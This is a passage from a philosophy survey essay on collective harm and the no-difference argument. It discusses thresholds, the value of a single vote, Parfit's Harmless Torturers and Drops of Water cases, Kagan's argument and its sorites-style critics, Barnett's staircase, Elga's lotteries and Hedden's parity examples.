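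Hedden notes that ignorance of these facts may not be enough. A shopper might have no idea how many chickens people will buy or where the thresholds are, but still have reason to believe that sales will be far from any threshold. This would be so if producers planned their output to keep demand well away from thresholds, as Richard seems to. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in a market with many independent producers, none of whom controls the total. Another reason to doubt it is that a manager's margin of safety moves with demand. A manager who always stocks 10% more than he expects to sell will normally base that expectation on past sales, so if sales drift downwards for long enough, he will order less. Even Richard would stop printing 20,000 shirts a month if his sales fell to zero, so his business must have other thresholds that Budolfson doesn't mention.

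Hedden's position therefore seems better for goods like chicken, given the evidence ordinary shoppers have, though it supports only a rough match between expected and average effects, not the exact figure of one chicken. Budolfson's objection is strongest when someone has detailed knowledge of a stable system over a short period.

### Infinitely many switches

Hedden doesn't think expected value can handle every triggering case. He imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. Everyone will spend eternity in heaven if only finitely many of them flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do. The case has a threshold, but nobody can be the one who crosses it, because a single flip can't change whether the total is finite or infinite. Each person's chance of making things worse is therefore exactly zero, so expected value gives nobody a reason to leave the switch alone.

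In the finite cases, the marginal effects of the acts add up to the total harm, but here every marginal effect is zero and the total harm is unlimited. So a threshold alone doesn't guarantee a reason for restraint, however terrible the harm beyond it. Hedden thinks that consequentialists can accept this, because infinities are strange and we have no settled judgment that flipping a switch in this case would be wrong. People face only finite cases. Whether all of those have thresholds is a separate question, and it is hardest to settle when each act changes the victims' condition by less than they can notice.

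### Voting to change the outcome

Everyone knows where the threshold is in a two-candidate election, and polls show roughly how far away it is, so voters are in much the same position as Richard's customers. Many philosophers have concluded that the chance of casting a decisive vote is too small to justify going to vote. In Jason Brennan's example, a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, and each of 122,293,322 voters has a 50.5% chance of voting for her. The expected value of one more vote for her is 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars.

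Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that this figure is wildly wrong. He considers a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight and believes that a candidate named Daisy would govern better than her opponent, Donald. Let *B* be the total benefit to the public if Daisy wins, *d* the probability that the vote is decisive and *c* the cost of voting. A decisive vote either makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, such a vote raises Daisy's chance of winning by a half, so voting is worthwhile when

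½ × *B* × *d* > *c*.

The larger the electorate, the smaller *d* is, but *B* grows because the result affects more people. If there are *N* citizens and Daisy's victory would benefit them by *b* each on average, then *B* = *bN*. Barnett shows that two conditions are together enough to make voting worthwhile:

1. The average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting (*b* > 2*c*).
2. The chance of casting a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens (*d* ≥ 1/*N*).

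If both hold, the expected benefit is at least ½ × *bN* × 1/*N* = ½*b*, which is more than *c*. The number of citizens cancels out, just as the size of the crate did.

The condition about benefits is often easy to meet. Barnett notes that the United States government collects about $10,000 a year in tax per citizen. If one candidate would spend this money 5% more efficiently than the other, the difference is worth $500 to each citizen, far more than it costs most people to vote.

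For the condition about chances, Barnett needs two assumptions about the votes that everyone else casts. The first, Narrow Upsets, is that if the leading candidate fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent. Barnett found twelve upsets in American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, and the leading candidate came that close in eleven of them. The second, Partial Unimodality, is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as to get any particular smaller share.

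Suppose that a million other people will vote and that Donald, who is behind, has a 10% chance of winning. By Narrow Upsets, there is at least a 5% chance that Daisy will get between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible totals, and by Partial Unimodality an exact tie is at least as likely as any other total in it. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. More generally, if *u* is the probability of an upset, *d* is at least 10*u*/*N*. If the candidates are equally likely to win, *d* is at least 5/*N*.

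Brennan gets his tiny figure by treating each vote as an independent toss of a slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the standard deviation of the total is only about 5,500 votes, and Daisy's expected total is about 611,000 votes, or some 110 standard deviations, above the halfway mark. Barnett calculates that on this model Donald's chance of winning or tying is less than 10⁻²⁶⁵², even though he is only one percentage point behind. Nobody should be that confident about an election. If each voter's chance of supporting Daisy is exactly 50% instead of 50.5%, the same model makes a single vote worth more than a million dollars. Barnett's own lower bound for the value of a vote in Brennan's example is about $135.

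The narrow normal distribution for Richard's T-shirts has the same flaw. Both calculations leave out the possibility that the forecast is wrong, and nearly all of the chance of making a difference comes from that possibility.

### Two hills

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept most of Barnett's argument but doubt Partial Unimodality. Suppose that Daisy is on course for 52% of the vote, but 4% of voters will follow a guru who currently favours her. If he changes his mind, she will get about 48%. A result near 50% is unlikely either way, so a graph of the probabilities has two peaks, and the tie that would make a vote decisive lies in the dip between them. The possibility of a terrorist attack just before the election could have the same effect, as could uncertainty about whether pollsters have learned to reach a certain group of voters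 or missed it altogether.

Liron and Enoch also give a real example. In the statistician Nate Silver's September 2014 Senate forecast, 52 Republican seats was the most likely result, but 49 or 50 seats were more likely than 51. They say that finding out how often the assumption fails would take empirical research.

A valley weakens Barnett's proof, but only a deep one overturns his conclusion. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the guru will change his mind, and that Daisy's share follows a normal distribution centred on 52% or 48%, depending on what he does, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A share of 48% is then more likely than a tie, so Partial Unimodality is false. But the chance of a tie is still about 5.4/*N*, well above the 1/*N* that Barnett needs. It falls below 1/*N* only if the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 of a point. A voter who knew what the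 guru would say could then predict the result more accurately than polls usually allow.

Barnett suggested to Liron and Enoch that valleys in the probabilities are irrelevant to what it makes sense for voters to do if the voters don't know about them. Liron and Enoch tentatively answer that uncertainty about the shape of the probabilities may differ in kind from uncertainty about the result. But someone calculating an expected effect has to combine all her uncertainty into one probability of a tie, and if she doesn't know where the valleys are, she has no reason to think the tie lies in one.

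### What a vote is worth in practice

The American Electoral College complicates the calculation because a voter can decide the result in her state without deciding who becomes president, as 200-Proof Liberals' *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out. In some states an upset is also far less likely than in Barnett's examples. The political scientist Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin used 2008 polls to estimate the chance that one vote would decide a presidential election. They put it at about one in 60 million for a randomly chosen voter and close to one in 10 million in a few key states, according to Reason (2012).

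A benefit of $500 to each of the country's roughly 300 million people totals $150 billion. By Barnett's formula, a one in 60 million chance then makes a vote worth $1,250 to the public, and a one in 10 million chance makes it worth $7,500. In a safe state, where the chance might be one in a billion, a vote would still be worth $75. These figures hold only if the voter knows which candidate is better. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that Daisy would do this much good and a 40% chance that Daisy would do as much harm, the value of her vote falls by four-fifths.

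The philosophers Loren Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan press this doubt about voters' judgment. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2020), Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the doubt has nothing to do with small chances, because a voter who might be backing the worse candidate would have just as much reason for doubt if her vote were certain to decide the election.

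Barnett uses an example from Parfit to answer people who feel that nobody should act on a chance of one in 60 million, however the arithmetic comes out. Parfit counted ignoring small chances among the five mistakes in moral mathematics that he identified. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. If there were 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components that had a one in a million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would occur about every ten days. A general policy of ignoring small chances can therefore be disastrous. The example less clearly settles the case of a single vote, since the engineers run their risk repeatedly and a voter takes part in few elections. But if many voters face similar chances, someone who ignores hers needs to explain why it matters that the chances are spread across different people.

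### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Even a real chance of doing harm may be too small to outweigh an ordinary pleasure. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that this creates a dilemma for the appeal to expected value. Her example is Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool, often flies away for the weekend and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Nefsky thinks it obvious that Lavish ought not to live like this, given what we know about climate change, but it is hard to explain why if no single drive is likely to affect the climate.

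The expected harm of each drive may be too small to make it wrong. Budolfson argues that if Lavish's drive pushed emissions over some threshold, the rest of the world's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later anyway. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny delay might change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that a delay is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, and that these chances cancel out. She allows that a drive could matter if global emissions one day peak exactly at a threshold and then decline, because every drive would then have been necessary for crossing it. But she considers this so unlikely that the expected harm of a drive might not outweigh Lavish's enjoyment.

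The peak here is like the butcher's total for the day, where a purchase matters only if the total is exactly a multiple of 25. Kagan grants from the start that this is unlikely. To prove that the expected harm is small, Nefsky would have to show that the damage at a threshold is not large in proportion to the low probability of reaching it, or that we know the peak will not fall on one. Chappell answers Budolfson's argument about consumer goods similarly, arguing that we can be confident that a threshold is far away only if other people's behaviour is stable or predictable. Someone who is thinking of changing her habits for moral reasons, at a time when social movements are urging people to do so, should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same.

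If expected and average effects match, the harm cannot in general be too small to outweigh the benefits. Suppose that *n* people's drives do total harm *B* and give total pleasure *g*. If *B* is greater than *g*, then *B*/*n* is greater than *g*/*n*, so the average drive does more expected harm than good. Individual drives may still do more good than harm, but if nearly all of them do, their total benefit probably exceeds their total harm, and it is no longer clear that people are together doing something they should stop. Chappell makes a similar point about another of Nefsky's examples, in which a thousand people each enjoy a massage in return for slightly increasing one victim's pain. If the pleasures add up to more than the pain, the example is no longer about inefficacy but about whether many small pleasures can justify one person's suffering.

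Nefsky's other possibility is that the expected harm of a drive outweighs the pleasure. Then Lavish acts wrongly, but so does Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning, cycles or takes the bus nearly everywhere, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods for a hike. We can suppose that one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, and that their alternatives are equally good, so the two drives have the same expected value. Nefsky finds it implausible that it would be wrong for someone who emits so little ever to take such a trip.

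A defender of expected value might say that Green enjoys her outing more because she has so few. Nefsky replies that this need not be so, since Lavish may enjoy her Sunday drive more because it is a ritual. Judging each woman's way of life as a whole does not help either. If each of Lavish's drives does a dollar's worth of expected harm and gives her two dollars' worth of pleasure, then 50 drives do $50 of expected harm and give $100 of pleasure. The total harm could outweigh the total pleasure only if later drives did more harm or gave less pleasure than earlier ones.

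Nefsky concludes that the duty must instead be what she calls an imperfect obligation. Lavish has to keep her emissions low enough over time, and Green, who already does, may drive to the woods without a weighty excuse. Committed consequentialists may accept that Green's drive is wrong, and Nefsky doesn't expect to persuade them. Her objection also doesn't refute all of their reply to the no-difference argument. According to that argument, Green doesn't have even a pro tanto reason to take the bus. A small expected harm would give her one, and Nefsky doesn't claim that Green has no such reason. But it would give Lavish the same reason on any given Sunday, so it can't explain why Lavish has a duty to cut back and Green doesn't.

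## Tiny effects spread over many people

A shopper may not know whether her purchase will trigger an order for 25 chickens, but if it does, she has plainly done harm. In other cases each person's act certainly has an effect, but one too small for anybody to notice. Parfit's best-known example is the Drops of Water. In Nefsky's version, ten thousand men in the desert are in great pain from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. These people can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be taken to the men and shared equally among them. Each pint adds a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to each man's share, which seems too little to change how anyone feels.

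Parfit's matching example of harm is the Harmless Torturers. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had his own victim and turned up the current on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but together they caused severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step.

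| | Bad Old Days | Harmless Torturers |
|---|---|---|
| Victims each torturer affects | 1 | 1,000 |
| Steps he adds for each of them | 1,000 | 1 |
| Steps he adds in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps each victim receives | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Parfit calls two cases like these a Glover pair, because he modelled them on Glover's example of the bandits and the beans. He argues that the two cases in a pair are morally equivalent. The victims suffer just as much under the new system, so the torturers act just as wrongly. Likewise, an altruist has as much reason to pour her pint of water into the cart as to carry it into the desert and give it to one man.

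Parfit can accept this without holding that many small discomforts can add up to something worse than one person's agony. That dispute is about outcomes that distribute suffering differently, and both outcomes in a Glover pair distribute it the same way. He also doesn't think the torturers deserve equal blame in both cases, because hurting one person badly may take more brutality, and some of the new recruits might have refused to work under the old system. Similarly, a soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who kills them from above the clouds, though his act is no worse.

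The torturers together do as much harm as before, but it doesn't follow that one torturer's refusal would do as much good. A torturer who refused to work in the Bad Old Days spared one person severe pain, whereas one who refuses now leaves each of a thousand people with 999 steps of current instead of 1,000. His refusal does as much good as before only if every step adds its share of pain, and someone who makes the no-difference argument will deny that.

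Parfit's 1984 book also included a case in which a single torturer acts alone. In 1988 Parfit replaced him with a torturer's innocent nephew, so that the guilt attached to the profession would not affect our judgment. The nephew is visiting while the torturers are on holiday, and his uncle invites him to press the button on the machine. Pressing it would raise each victim's current by one imperceptible step, as it does on any other day. Many people think the nephew would do nothing wrong by pressing it. If so, the effects of a single press can't make pressing wrong on ordinary days either, and we would have to appeal to what the torturers do together.

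Parfit thinks the nephew would be acting wrongly. Suppose the machines are already half primed, as if half the torturers had pressed their buttons, and the uncle says lightning caused a short circuit. The nephew is acting alone if this is true, but joining several hundred torturers if it is a lie. The effect on the victims is the same either way, and Parfit thinks the moral objection is the same too. This version is more convincing than the holiday one because the first step above zero may cause no pain at all, while some torturer causes the step from 500 to 501 every working day.

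Few everyday harms have quite this structure. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, points out that a passenger's flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide, and he puts the damage at a double-digit number of dollars. He also cites Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy life. A short drive may do no noticeable harm, but it is part of a year's driving by the same person, which we can criticize as a whole. A torturer who presses his button once is harder to criticize because his act is not part of a larger pattern of his own.

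### Whether pain can worsen unnoticed

Kagan finds it hard to accept Parfit's view that pain can worsen without the sufferer noticing. He allows that imperceptible harms may explain some cases, if there is more to a good life than how it feels. But pain is bad because of how it feels. Going from 777 steps of current to 778 may make a victim's neurons fire faster, but if he can't tell the difference and feels no worse, Kagan doesn't see why that should matter.

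Hedden answers that we should distinguish a pain from what the sufferer can know about it. Some animals may feel pain without being able to make any judgments about it. Such an animal could never tell that one of its pains was worse than another, but it would be absurd to conclude that they were all equally bad. So a difference in pain can matter even if the sufferer can't detect it. This removes one reason for denying that each step on the torture machine adds to the pain, but doesn't show that each step does.

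Measuring instruments also can't show whether a tiny increase in current adds to a victim's pain. Spiekermann notes that if you cut a piece of butter in half, the halves may feel equally heavy although a precise scale would show a difference, and it would be crazy to insist that they weigh the same because they feel the same. A victim could similarly see the current rise on a voltmeter. But the butter example is about weight, which a scale measures, whereas our question is about pain, which a voltmeter doesn't measure. Spiekermann has some sympathy for replacing felt harm with a better-informed measure, but he thinks anyone who does so must explain what makes an act wrong when nobody experiences its consequences.

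### Kagan's argument from the victim's reports

Kagan thinks that consequentialists can condemn the torturers without believing in unnoticed pain. He considers a single victim and a thousand people with one switch each. State 0 is the state in which all the switches are off, state 1 the one in which a single switch is on, and so on. His argument runs:

1. In state 0 the victim is in no pain, and if we ask him whether he is in pain, he will answer no.
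2. In state 1,000 he is in agony and will answer yes.
3. If two states feel the same to him, he will give the same answer in both.
4. So if every state felt the same as the one before it, he would answer no in state 1, in state 2 and in every later state, including state 1,000.
5. This contradicts step 2, so at least one state must feel different from the one before it.

The victim's answer may change gradually from a confident no to a yes. He may begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He may also miss the difference between two neighbouring states when he compares them directly. Kagan suggests that state 66 might feel just like state 0 while state 67 does not, so that the victim can tell 66 from 67 only by comparing each with a third state.

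Kagan concludes that there are no genuine imperceptible difference cases, at least where the harm lies in how people feel. At some point an extra switch changes what the victim feels. Nobody knows which switch will do this, so each torturer risks making him feel worse and is in the same position as the butcher's customers. Every such case is a triggering case, though it may have many small triggers instead of a few large ones. Chappell argues similarly in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that philosophers have misdescribed these cases. Either many of the acts do a very small amount of harm each, or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

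In a 2019 survey discussed on Philosophy, et cetera, Nefsky says that some acts have only a chance of making a very tiny difference. But each of Parfit's torturers affects a thousand people. If a torturer doesn't know which steps make a victim's pain worse, pressing his button adds, in expectation, a thousandth of the pain that all the steps cause that victim. Over a thousand victims, that adds up to one person's agony, which is what he inflicted in the Bad Old Days. If Kagan is right, the two members of the Glover pair have the same expected harm even if most steps do nothing.

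### The sorites paradox and Nefsky's reply

Kagan's argument closely resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle that seems to arise from words with blurred boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) uses the example of a heap of wheat. One grain does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, nor does any larger number. The premises look true and the conclusion is plainly false, but philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies.

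The torture machine raises the same puzzle. The victim is not in pain in state 0. If he is not in pain in one state, it seems that one more switch can't put him in pain. It would follow that he is not in pain in state 1,000. Kagan's opponents can't accept this conclusion, but they may wonder whether its absurdity proves that a particular switch made the difference. A man with a full head of hair can go bald one hair at a time, and many people doubt that this proves there was a single hair whose loss made him bald.

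Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan develops this doubt. According to Barnett's *No Free Lunch*, Nefsky distinguishes two versions of the argument. The direct version relies only on the victim's sensations, not on what he says. On this version, if no step makes his pain worse, his pain must be no worse at the end than at the start, which is absurd. Nefsky objects that this treats "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". It assumes a solution to a paradox that has no generally accepted solution.

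The other version of Kagan's argument relies on the victim's answers. These must change at some point, but Nefsky asks why we should treat them as perfect indicators of what he feels. Spiekermann describes a victim who says, perhaps sincerely, that his present state feels just like the last one and also that he is now in pain, although he said a moment ago that he wasn't. Kagan replies that the reports are immediate and spontaneous descriptions of experience. Hedden answers that something other than experience, such as tissue damage, might still influence them. If Kagan stipulates that it doesn't, he may as well argue from the experiences themselves, as the direct version does.

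Kagan denies that he is offering a solution to the sorites paradox. He thinks that someone who adds grains to a pile only has to claim that no grain turns a non-heap into a heap, and can admit that some grains make a perceptible difference. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the perceptible difference must show up between two neighbouring states. Spiekermann thinks it need not, because "feels the same as" is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. A long enough row of colour patches can run from green to orange even though nobody can tell any patch from the one next to it.

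Kagan's argument has another gap. Even if some state feels different from the one before it, it might not feel worse. Hedden compares this to two paintings that look different but are equally beautiful.

Philosophers still disagree about how much Nefsky's objections show. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable because of them. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that they reveal serious shortcomings but thinks they leave open whether Kagan's conclusion is true. Gunnemyr's reading seems better, because every case could have a threshold even if Kagan's argument fails to prove it.

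### Repeated trials and third states

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy gave a more careful version of the argument from reports before Kagan wrote. They imagine a victim with unlimited time who tries every setting many times, perhaps infinitely many, and each time describes the pain as well as he can. His records show what he is generally disposed to say about each setting, not just what he happened to say in one trial. The records for the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, so the records for some two neighbouring settings must differ too. Hedden grants that the victim must then be sensitive to some difference between those two settings, but he need not feel that difference, so even these fuller records don't show that the settings feel different to him.

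Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore also recommend many trials that compare settings far apart. They suggest that how a current feels may depend on the current that came before it, so comparing adjacent settings may hide a real difference. Spiekermann objects that their proposal was meant for a different problem, Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. The self-torturer turns up the current on himself one notch at a time and ends up in a state he would never have chosen. It makes sense for him to correct his judgments to avoid this, but it is less clear why a torturer must be guided by corrected judgments that his victim has never made.

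Gunnemyr argues that three leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. On the epistemic view, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. Three-valued logic allows some statements to be neither true nor false. Supervaluationism treats a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Gunnemyr adds that the threshold might not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, an act that crosses an imperceptible threshold does no morally relevant harm.

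Gunnemyr considers and rejects two ways to repair Kagan's argument. The first assumes that "cannot perceive the difference between" is a transitive relation, but the row of colours casts doubt on that. The second assumes that two neighbouring states can always be told apart by comparing each with a third, an idea of Kagan's that Gunnemyr calls triangulation.

Triangulation may not avoid the sorites paradox. The victim can't tell state 0 from itself but can easily tell it from state 1,000, so it seems there must be a first state that he can tell from state 0, which distinguishes that state from the one before it. But "can be told apart from state 0" may have a blurred boundary. If the victim's judgments waver over a long stretch of states, there may be no first one that he can tell from state 0.

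### Barnett's staircase

Barnett tries to show that a single drop of water can matter without relying on a sorites series or on anyone's reports. He argues against a principle he calls No Small Improvement, according to which adding or removing one drop can't make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse. If the principle were true, he argues, we could gain a benefit without giving anything up.

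Suppose that ten thousand travellers have canteens that each hold a pint, or ten thousand drops, and that we have 5,000 pints to share among them. We find a distribution that relieves as much suffering as possible. Then we take one drop from everyone who has any water. Since no canteen holds more than a pint, at least 5,000 people have some, so we collect at least half a pint, which we give to someone who will benefit from it. According to No Small Improvement, nobody is worse off for losing a drop, so total suffering has fallen, which contradicts our assumption that the original distribution was the best possible.

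Barnett admits that a defender of the principle can deny that there is a best distribution, perhaps because suffering is too imprecise for one to exist. His second argument avoids this reply. In it, the travellers come to a staircase with ten thousand steps, and one traveller stands on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom proposes that she go to the top and that everyone else move down one step.

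1. Each of the other 9,999 travellers loses one drop, so according to No Small Improvement none of them suffers more.
2. The traveller who moves to the top gains 9,999 drops, so she suffers much less.
3. If one person's suffering falls substantially and nobody else's changes, total suffering falls.
4. But there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens as before. If the travellers all experience thirst in the same way, total suffering has not changed.
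5. So No Small Improvement is false.

The result is even more absurd if the travellers repeat the move. After ten thousand moves, everyone is back where she started, although each move was supposed to reduce the total suffering.

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) notes that some critics have challenged the principle about groups in step 3. Even if Barnett is right, he has shown only that some drop makes a difference to somebody, not that every drop does. In the Drops of Water, the men all receive the same amount. If they also have the same tolerance for thirst, one more drop each might help all of them or none. An altruist who doesn't know which can still appeal to the chance of helping, so Barnett's argument offers a better way to support Kagan's conclusion.

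A version of the staircase also bears on Glover pairs. Barnett adapts an argument from Parfit that makes it hard to maintain that concentrated help matters more than dispersed help when both relieve the same amount of suffering. Suppose we add an empty canteen below step 1 and an extra traveller, Zoe. We can leave her at the bottom, or move her to the top and everyone else down one step. Moving her gives her a whole pint, and leaving her there gives each of the others one more drop. If concentrated help matters more, we should move her, although both options put one traveller on each step. Voorhoeve can answer that a small claim counts against a large one only if a person could permissibly satisfy the small claim for herself instead of the large one for someone else. Nobody may keep one drop when a stranger needs a whole pint, so the other travellers' claims don't count against Zoe's, however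 many there are.

Elga replaces Barnett's crowd of travellers with a single victim's chances. In his example, a thousand people each decide whether to raise a machine's power by one level. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 causes horrible discomfort. We must choose between two lotteries for the victim.

| | Chance of level 0 | Chance of each level from 1 to 999 | Chance of level 1,000 |
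|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Lottery B | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lottery B is obviously worse for the victim, because it replaces a chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort and changes nothing else. But we can run both lotteries with a single draw, so that whatever number comes up, B puts the machine one level higher than A. If no level is worse than the one below it, B is then guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off than A would. If we may do anything that is guaranteed to leave the only person affected no worse off, we may choose B for him.

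Elga assumes that it is wrong to choose the worse of two lotteries for a victim when nothing else is at stake. So at least one of the two ideas that led to B must be false. Either some level is worse than the one below it, or an act can be wrong even if it is guaranteed to make nobody worse off. The no-difference argument works only if both possibilities are false. Elga doesn't say which of them is true, and he doesn't have to solve the sorites paradox or identify the level at which things get worse.

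### Parity

Hedden thinks that some level of the torture machine must be worse than the one below it, because "is exactly as painful as" is transitive, like "is exactly as tall as". If every level were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Hedden thinks our feeling that neighbouring levels are equally painful supports only the claim that they are *almost* exactly as painful as each other, and small differences can add up to a large one.

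This argument also applies to matters other than experience, such as fairness. In one of Nefsky's examples, two poor communities have equal claims to a supply of clean water, and a few drops more or less for one of them don't seem to make the division any less fair. Hedden replies that "exactly as fair as" is transitive too. But his argument shows only that some state is not exactly as good as the one before it, which does not always mean that it is worse.

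A job in philosophy might be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 a year would make the philosophy job the better one, but it may well not. Philosophers say that such options are on a par. Parity can arise when several things matter and there is no exact rate at which to trade one against another. The ordinary torture machine varies only the intensity of one kind of pain, so Hedden thinks that parity doesn't arise there. He therefore imagines a machine that alternates between two kinds:

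| Switches on | What the victim feels |
|---|---|
| 0 | Throbbing pain of intensity 1 |
| 1 | Burning pain of intensity 2 |
| 2 | Throbbing pain of intensity 3 |
| 3 | Burning pain of intensity 4 |

The pattern continues until the pain is excruciating. Hedden stipulates that each burning pain is on a par with throbbing pains one degree stronger or weaker. So no single switch makes things worse, which means this is not a triggering case. Yet any state is worse than the one two steps earlier, and the last is far worse than the first. Hedden suggests that climate change may be similar, because a small increase in emissions leaves some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, and there may be no exact way to weigh these effects against each other.

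Miriam Schoenfield defends a principle that you may choose either of two options if you are certain that neither will bring about greater value than the other. This would allow everyone to flip a switch. Hedden shows that a rival rule, which Caspar Hare calls Prospectism, forbids it. Under Prospectism, we consider every way of assigning numerical values to the outcomes that respects all the rankings we already accept. If two outcomes are on a par, either can be assigned the higher value, or both the same value. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of these assignments, no alternative has a higher expected value.

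Suppose there are a thousand switches and you think that any number of other people, from 0 to 999, is equally likely to flip theirs. If you flip yours, the victim faces Elga's lottery B. If you don't, he faces lottery A. Every state from 1 to 999 has the same chance either way, so those states cancel out, however we rank them. If *V*(*k*) is the value of the state with *k* switches on, leaving yours alone is better in expectation by

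(*V*(0) − *V*(1,000)) / 1,000.

This is positive on every acceptable way of assigning values, because they all rank state 0 above state 1,000. So Prospectism forbids you to flip the switch, even though you know that flipping it will not make the outcome worse.

Hedden acknowledges that this result is counterintuitive and claims only that it follows if a rule like Prospectism is correct. In one argument for the rule, two prizes are on a par, and a coin toss has decided which one went into each of two closed boxes. A $5 note lies on top of the left-hand box. Under Prospectism, you should take the left-hand box, because it gives you the same chance of each prize plus $5. Schoenfield's principle permits either choice, because $5 is too little to make one prize better than the other. Leaving the $5 seems odd, and choosing lottery B for a victim seems even odder.

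The result also depends on what you expect other people to do. If you know exactly how many others will flip their switches, you are choosing between two neighbouring states that are on a par, and Prospectism permits either. If you are less certain, flipping may still be impermissible. Suppose there are only two switches and a 60% chance that the other person will flip theirs. Flipping yours is then permissible only if we can reasonably rank the middle state at least three times as far below the best state as the worst state is. That is hard to believe if the middle state is a burning pain of intensity 2 and the worst state is a throbbing pain of intensity 3.

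### If there is no sharp threshold

Many people will still find it incredible that one drop or one switch could mark the point at which someone becomes worse off. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, argue that such sharp boundaries may result from a gradual decline in "normative resilience", which would make them less surprising. But if no step is worse than the one before it, Kagan's claim that every case is a triggering case is false, and so is Parfit's claim that each torturer adds a little to every victim's pain.

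A torturer who is uncertain what the others will do still has a reason to refrain. If he thinks every number of them is equally likely to press, pressing his own button replaces lottery A with lottery B, which is worse for every victim whether or not there is a threshold. By the calculation above, on any acceptable assignment of values, the expected harm to each victim is a thousandth of the difference between no current and full current. With a thousand victims, this again adds up to what one victim suffered in the Bad Old Days. To accept this reason, the torturer has to give up the principle that an act guaranteed to make nobody worse off is always permissible.

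It may instead be indeterminate whether a single step makes things worse. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, Theron Pummer suggests that this indeterminacy would be a reason against taking the step. He compares a procedure that will certainly leave you as well off as you are with one that makes it indeterminate whether you will suffer horribly for decades. You seem to have a reason to avoid the second. But Pummer admits that one could conclude only that it is indeterminate whether you have such a reason. In reply to Pummer, Chappell rejects the idea that the harm is indeterminate, arguing that words like "catastrophe" are vague but the underlying harms are precise.

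These replies give less reason for restraint to a torturer who is certain that the other 999 will press. If there is no threshold, he knows that his press will not make the outcome worse, and because he is certain about the others, he is not choosing a worse lottery either. Spiekermann tries to condemn such acts by considering small groups. Suppose a victim never notices one extra press but always notices two, so that any two presses can make a difference together. Spiekermann proposes that a torturer adds to the expected harm by pressing if the others in such a group might press but also might not.

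This departs from the usual idea of an act's consequences, which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. It gives no reason for restraint when that behaviour really is fixed. Spiekermann accepts this for a man who pours a pint into a natural flood, and for a torturer who arrives to find that 999 buttons are already down. Parfit would say that both are like the nephew and the lightning. But Spiekermann's condition also fails when a torturer is certain that his colleagues are about to press, because there is no chance that they won't. If all thousand are equally certain of one another, his proposal gives none of them a reason to hold back, and any objection to what each one does must rest on something other than its expected effect.

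## When others would cause the harm anyway

Some agents excuse their part in a harm by saying that other people would have caused the same harm without them. A gunman can kill a man with one bullet, and a weapons chemist may spend years on research that later leads to thousands of deaths. A torturer whose 999 colleagues are certain to press their buttons can say that his own press adds next to nothing, but the gunman and the chemist can't say this because what they do is clearly big enough to matter.

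The gunman's case is one of overdetermination and the chemist's is one of pre-emption, so they need to know different things. To judge whether holding his fire would save the victim, the gunman has to predict what the other gunman is about to do. To judge whether turning down the job would slow the research, the chemist has to predict how the employer and the other applicants would respond.

### Two men who shoot at once

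Philosophers disagree about which of Parfit's two gunmen killed the victim, since either bullet would have been enough. If a cause has to be necessary for its effect, neither man killed him. Some say each shot was necessary for his exact death, since a single bullet would have killed him in a slightly different way. Others say a cause only has to be operative and sufficient. Parfit thinks we can leave this unsettled, because killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, and neither shot did that.

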